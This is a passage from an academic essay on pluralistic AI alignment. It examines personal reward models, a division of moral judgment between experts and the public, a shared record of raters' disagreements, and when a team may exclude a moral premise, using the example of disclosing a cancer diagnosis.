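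Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built reward models of this kind in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their system shows a person some examples, asks for her comments, and suggests which considerations seem to be guiding her answers and which others she might consider. A language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new cases.

In one of two studies, nine people from the University of Waterloo decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in scenarios adapted from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.46. The personal reward models predicted their choices with 65% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). With 20 test scenarios per person, it amounts to about 13 correct predictions per person instead of 11.

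The baseline was also built separately for each person, using their explanations of example cases but not the reflective dialogue, so the comparison tests the value of reflection, not of separate models for separate people. With two options, a kappa of 0.46 implies that pairs of participants agreed on average at least 73% of the time. Another participant's answers would therefore probably have predicted a person's choices better than her own reward model did.

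Blair and colleagues also trained conventional neural networks with up to 30 labelled examples per person, compared with six for the conversational models. The networks received each scenario as a list of numbers. A network trained on everyone's answers reached 77%, and separate networks for each person averaged 79%.

Personal models did relatively better in the other study, where 21 participants judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully. Agreement was lower (kappa 0.34). The reflective models scored 68%, compared with 59% without reflection and 48% for the network trained on everyone's answers. The scores weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. Personal standards thus seem most useful when people disagree a lot and each has given few labels, though neither study asked anyone to judge a step of moral reasoning.

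Dialogue can also change the standard it is meant to reveal. Several participants revised their idea of respect after seeing the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues interpret this as people working out what they value. That is plausible, but a system that suggests considerations can also influence which ones people adopt.

A more serious problem is that moral advice often affects someone other than the user. In the diagnosis case, the user might be a son who wants his mother kept in the dark. A reward model built to his standard would give a high score to a weighing that favours silence, and his mother would have no say. A defender could let the user choose only among premises that others can reasonably accept, and keep facts and inferences the same for everyone. Snoswell and colleagues similarly want models that users can steer within commonsense bounds. But then someone other than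 the user has to set those bounds.

### A record of who accepts what

Developers could avoid choosing one group by storing each rater's labels, reasons and relevant background. For step 3, the record might show that most raters accept the rule, most of those who reject it think families should receive bad news first, and a few misread the exception. A team could train different models on the same record, or one model that shows users where people disagree.

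Critics will say that this only postpones the decision, since a doctor who asks what to do needs more than a list of opinions. Presenting every dispute as open can also mislead, because it treats a step that 95% of raters accept like one that half accept. And if most of the recorded opinions come from academics, a view that is rare elsewhere could look common.

Postponing the decision still has some value, because different uses call for different choices. A hospital could train a model on the standards its doctors must follow, while a teacher could use the same record of labels to show students several positions. Schuster and Kilov argue that people can accept controversial decisions by unelected officials if there is indirect democratic oversight and the officials give reasonable justifications that others can contest. This suggests another reason to keep the record: a patients' group could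 see whose judgments lay behind a model's advice, provided the raters had agreed to share their moral views in some protected form.

### Dividing the work between specialists and a wider group

A team could also have different people judge different parts of a step. Specialists would judge the facts and inferences, and a wider group would judge the moral premises and weights. A step would be sound if it passed both tests.

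Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, tried a similar division for a chatbot that answers mental health questions. They argue that ordinary ratings mix what people want with their predictions about how to get it. Two people may both want a user in crisis to survive but prefer different replies because they disagree about what would help. The researchers therefore asked the public about objectives and asked experts which rules would achieve them.

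About 300 Americans took part in a discussion that produced draft objectives. Seven mental health experts refined the drafts, and about 300 more members of the public voted on them. The final sets of objectives had between 96% and 98% support, and at least 92% in every demographic group the team examined. An earlier policy on the same subject, which mixed objectives with methods, had 76% support.

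Konya and colleagues suspect that separating values from predictions explains the increase. People may also have accepted the objectives more easily because they could endorse several good outcomes without saying which should take priority in a particular case. Nearly everyone might approve of both honesty and sparing people distress, but that would not settle whether step 5 is correct.

The experts' judgments were less clear-cut than the public's. For each rule and objective, the team subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hinder the objective from the share who thought it would help. The average was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some rules probably had nothing to do with some objectives, which would lower the average, but the result hardly suggests that the experts agreed on every factual question.

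Applied to the diagnosis case, the division would look like this:

| Step | Specialists judge | The wider group judges | Where the division breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The family has asked for silence | Whether the case says so | Whether the request matters | Hardly anywhere |
| 2. Silence would stop her planning | Whether patients plan without hearing a prognosis | Whether losing that chance counts against silence | Someone must decide what counts as planning |
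| 3. Respect requires telling competent patients | Whether the rule follows from respect | Whether the rule is acceptable | The inference depends on what respect means |
| 4. The family's request is not her wish | Whether the case meets the rule's conditions | Whether a family may speak for her | Whose wish it is can be a moral question |
| 5. The duty to tell outweighs her distress | How severe and lasting the distress is likely to be | How much it should count | The weights depend on which facts people hear |
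| 6. The doctor should ask her and tell her | Whether this follows | Whether they accept it | The two groups can reach conflicting verdicts |

The division works well for step 2. An oncologist can correct a mistaken belief about how patients react, but her medical knowledge doesn't give her opinion extra weight on whether planning matters. The division could also reduce disagreement over step 5. Suppose 60% of the wider group accept the weighing however long the distress lasts, 20% accept it only if the distress is usually brief, and 20% reject it either way. Good evidence that the distress is usually brief would raise support from 60% to 80%, and the remaining disagreement would be about values.

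Step 3 is harder to divide. An ethicist who thinks respect means supporting a person's own choices will judge that the rule follows, but one who thinks respect includes letting a family carry a burden for its sick members will judge that it doesn't. If the specialists all hold the first view, they will settle a moral question while appearing to judge only an inference. The team could first ask the wider group to choose a definition of respect, but a precise enough definition might already contain the rule.

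A similar problem affects step 4. Specialists can check whether the patient has ever refused to hear bad news. But some people don't sharply distinguish her wish from her family's, and for them the statement that the request "is not her wish" assumes an individualist view. Whether she is competent also depends partly on how much understanding a person should need to be allowed to decide for herself.

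Step 6 combines the two groups' verdicts. The specialists may say that the conclusion follows, while most of the wider group accept each premise but reject the conclusion. This is the voting paradox again, this time across two panels. The team could stop asking the wider group about the conclusion, but it would lose a useful warning that something in the argument is wrong.

Dividing the questions between specialists and the wider group would therefore work better than strictly dividing authority between them. Specialists could mark a step "follows if respect means supporting her own choices", and the wider group could say whether they accept that meaning. Either group could also flag a question that the other should answer. This would take more time per step, so a team might reserve it for steps on which an initial panel disagrees.

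### Whether a team may exclude a premise

Every approach so far needs some limit on which premises are acceptable, and existing projects already apply limits. The *Collective Constitutional AI* team removed hateful statements before others could vote on them, and OpenAI set aside some public proposals on principle or because they were impractical.

A team can reject a premise without a moral argument if it is factually false, such as the claim that cancer is contagious, or if it contradicts something else the same rater has said. Popularity is a poor test because it might have excluded step 3 in 1961, when few American doctors told patients they had cancer.

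Schuster and Kilov offer a moral test based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. They count a disagreement as reasonable if each side's worldview is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as freedom of thought, individual rights and tolerance. Snoswell and colleagues likewise want a model's verdicts to fall within an acceptable range, though only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed checked for this.

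Two raters might both reject step 3 for different reasons. One thinks that any seriously ill person, man or woman, is entitled to have the family carry bad news for them. The other thinks that a wife has no right to know what her husband has decided to hide. The liberal test clearly excludes the second premise, which denies the patient equal standing. It is less clear whether the test excludes the first. A strict reading of individual rights would exclude that premise too, along with a view that many of the older Korean Americans in Los Angeles seem to have held.

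The liberal test is itself a moral premise, and the second rater has no reason to accept it. One reply is that a project that gives people's judgments equal weight already assumes that they have equal standing. A rater who denies this standing to wives is asking for a privilege that the project can't consistently grant him. This argument justifies excluding only premises that imply some people's interests or judgments don't count, so it gives no reason to exclude the first rater's view of families.

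A team should also keep a rater whose premise it excludes. The second rater may still judge reliably whether the family has asked for silence, and he may notice the gap in step 4. The team can keep his label on step 3 in the record, marked as resting on an excluded premise, without using it to reward a model. To apply this policy, the team has to ask raters why they chose their labels, because raters with acceptable and unacceptable premises can give the same label.
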